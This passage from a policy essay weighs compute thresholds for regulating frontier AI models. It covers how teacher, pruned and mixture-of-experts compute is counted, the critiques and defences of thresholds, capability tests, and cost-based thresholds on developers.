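The clause counts the compute used to run a teacher model, but not the compute used to train one that supplies only outputs. Casper and colleagues believe that a standard with this gap may achieve very little. Legislators who agree could add "or outputs" to paragraph 3, but the rule would then also cover some weak students of strong teachers, for which the teacher's compute is a poor indicator of capability.

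### Whether compute is worth counting at all

A careful counting rule is of little use if compute has little to do with risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker adds that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its specific abilities, so nobody can say how many operations it will take for a dangerous ability to appear.

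Hooker also argues that a vague operation count is easy to manipulate once the law depends on it. A developer could have avoided Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, for example, by keeping biological data below half of the total. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based largely on Hooker's essay, warns that developers might hold down training compute and improve their models in other ways. The primer isn't independent support for the essay, because Hooker led Cohere's research arm at the time.

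For mixture-of-experts models, Hooker recommends including the operations for all experts, because the model's performance depends on all of them. This advice is ambiguous, because for V3 it could mean either the operations that all the experts performed or the much higher dense-equivalent count. Cohere is more cautious and says that adding up all the experts may exaggerate the risk, while counting them one by one may understate it.

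Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misunderstands the purpose of compute thresholds, which are only a first filter. They also say that inventing a more efficient method is ordinary progress, not evasion, and that a regulator can respond by moving the threshold.

That is a fair answer to the comparisons between old large models and new small ones, but it doesn't answer the complaint about vague counting. Masking 80% of the parameters can change the declared total by a factor of five, and the range for the iterative search is hundredfold. Heim and Koessler consider the exact measurement method unimportant because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a factor of five is equivalent to about 14 months of growth, and a factor of one hundred to more than three years.

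Some capability gains also come from the compute used to run a model, which no training count includes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual can often replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Adding this compute to the total would be difficult because the amount depends on how people use the model. *Beyond Training* found no existing regime that imposes duties based on such compute.

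*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts researchers into those who support well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only together with better measures of risk. They disagree mainly over how much should depend on the compute count. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, a crude measure is good enough, provided all developers calculate it the same way.

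### Testing capabilities, or regulating developers

Capability tests would avoid the dispute about zeros. A winning ticket and the dense network it came from would get about the same result, and a pruned derivative would be judged on what it can do. Maldonado's article on the 2026 state laws, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists pruning, distillation and sparse upcycling among the ways to get a capable model without a large training run. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities.

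Hooker suggests a similar threshold that would cover the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. This threshold would be relative, like the European Union's poverty line of 60% of median income, and would keep the number of covered models manageable as the technology changes. But a developer couldn't be sure of its model's ranking before training, so precautions that should begin during the run would need another trigger.

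Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that somebody must still decide which models to test. Testing every model would be expensive, hurt start-ups most and mostly cover models that are obviously harmless. It recommends using compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which restrictions apply. It also mentions a clause in earlier versions of SB 1047 that would have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. The clause could cover a pruned derivative without counting its parent's training compute, but a regulator would need test results to apply it.

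Transformer is less convincing on cheating, where it doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its compute. The developer of a masked model wouldn't have to lie, because it could choose the reading of an unclear rule that gave the lower count and disclose its method if anyone asked.

Capability triggers can also be gamed. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Regulators depend heavily on those same developers for information about risks, and a model's abilities are especially hard to determine while it is still training.

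Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The number of zeros in a training run would therefore not affect whether a company is covered. A covered company would regularly disclose major new capabilities and the precautions it had taken across all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute rules to lead to audits of training practices that burden companies and regulators without making anyone safer.

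A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion threshold. The threshold's proponents reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They take the risk of missing smaller developers more seriously, and admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

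The iterative search shows how large that gap could be. Its eleven masked runs would cost about $230 million, so a company with no other large AI expenses would be exempt despite executing 3.3 × 10^26 operations. A cost threshold for each model, which Casper and colleagues recommend alongside the one for compute, would cover the search if legislators set it at $100 million and included the earlier runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations, or with $100 million of compute, brings the whole company under the rules, so the count would matter mainly for a company's first large model.

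### The effect on efficient methods

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways to use less compute. Pruning is one of those ways, and strict counting might discourage it.

The worry is mostly misplaced for zeros. Under the model clause, a developer whose software skips zeros can leave the skipped operations out of the count, but one whose chips still multiply them has saved no arithmetic. An active-parameter count would give both developers the same reduction, leaving less reason to write software that skips zeros. The clause does penalise people who use masks for other purposes, such as making a model easier to understand. Their experiments are far below the thresholds today, but a regulator might need to add an exemption if they grew.

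The rule on earlier runs has a more serious drawback. The developer has to declare the derivative at 3.2 × 10^25 operations, although making it took only 1.6 × 10^24 new ones. A model of the same size trained from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24, and the developer can declare it exempt. The rule therefore favours a method that uses almost four times as much new compute and may well produce a worse model.

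A regulator could reduce that burden by letting the developer reuse the parent's risk assessment for the smaller model and report only what changed. The smaller model's high count would then add little work for a developer that had already assessed the parent, but a developer that had never reported the parent would have to meet all the duties.
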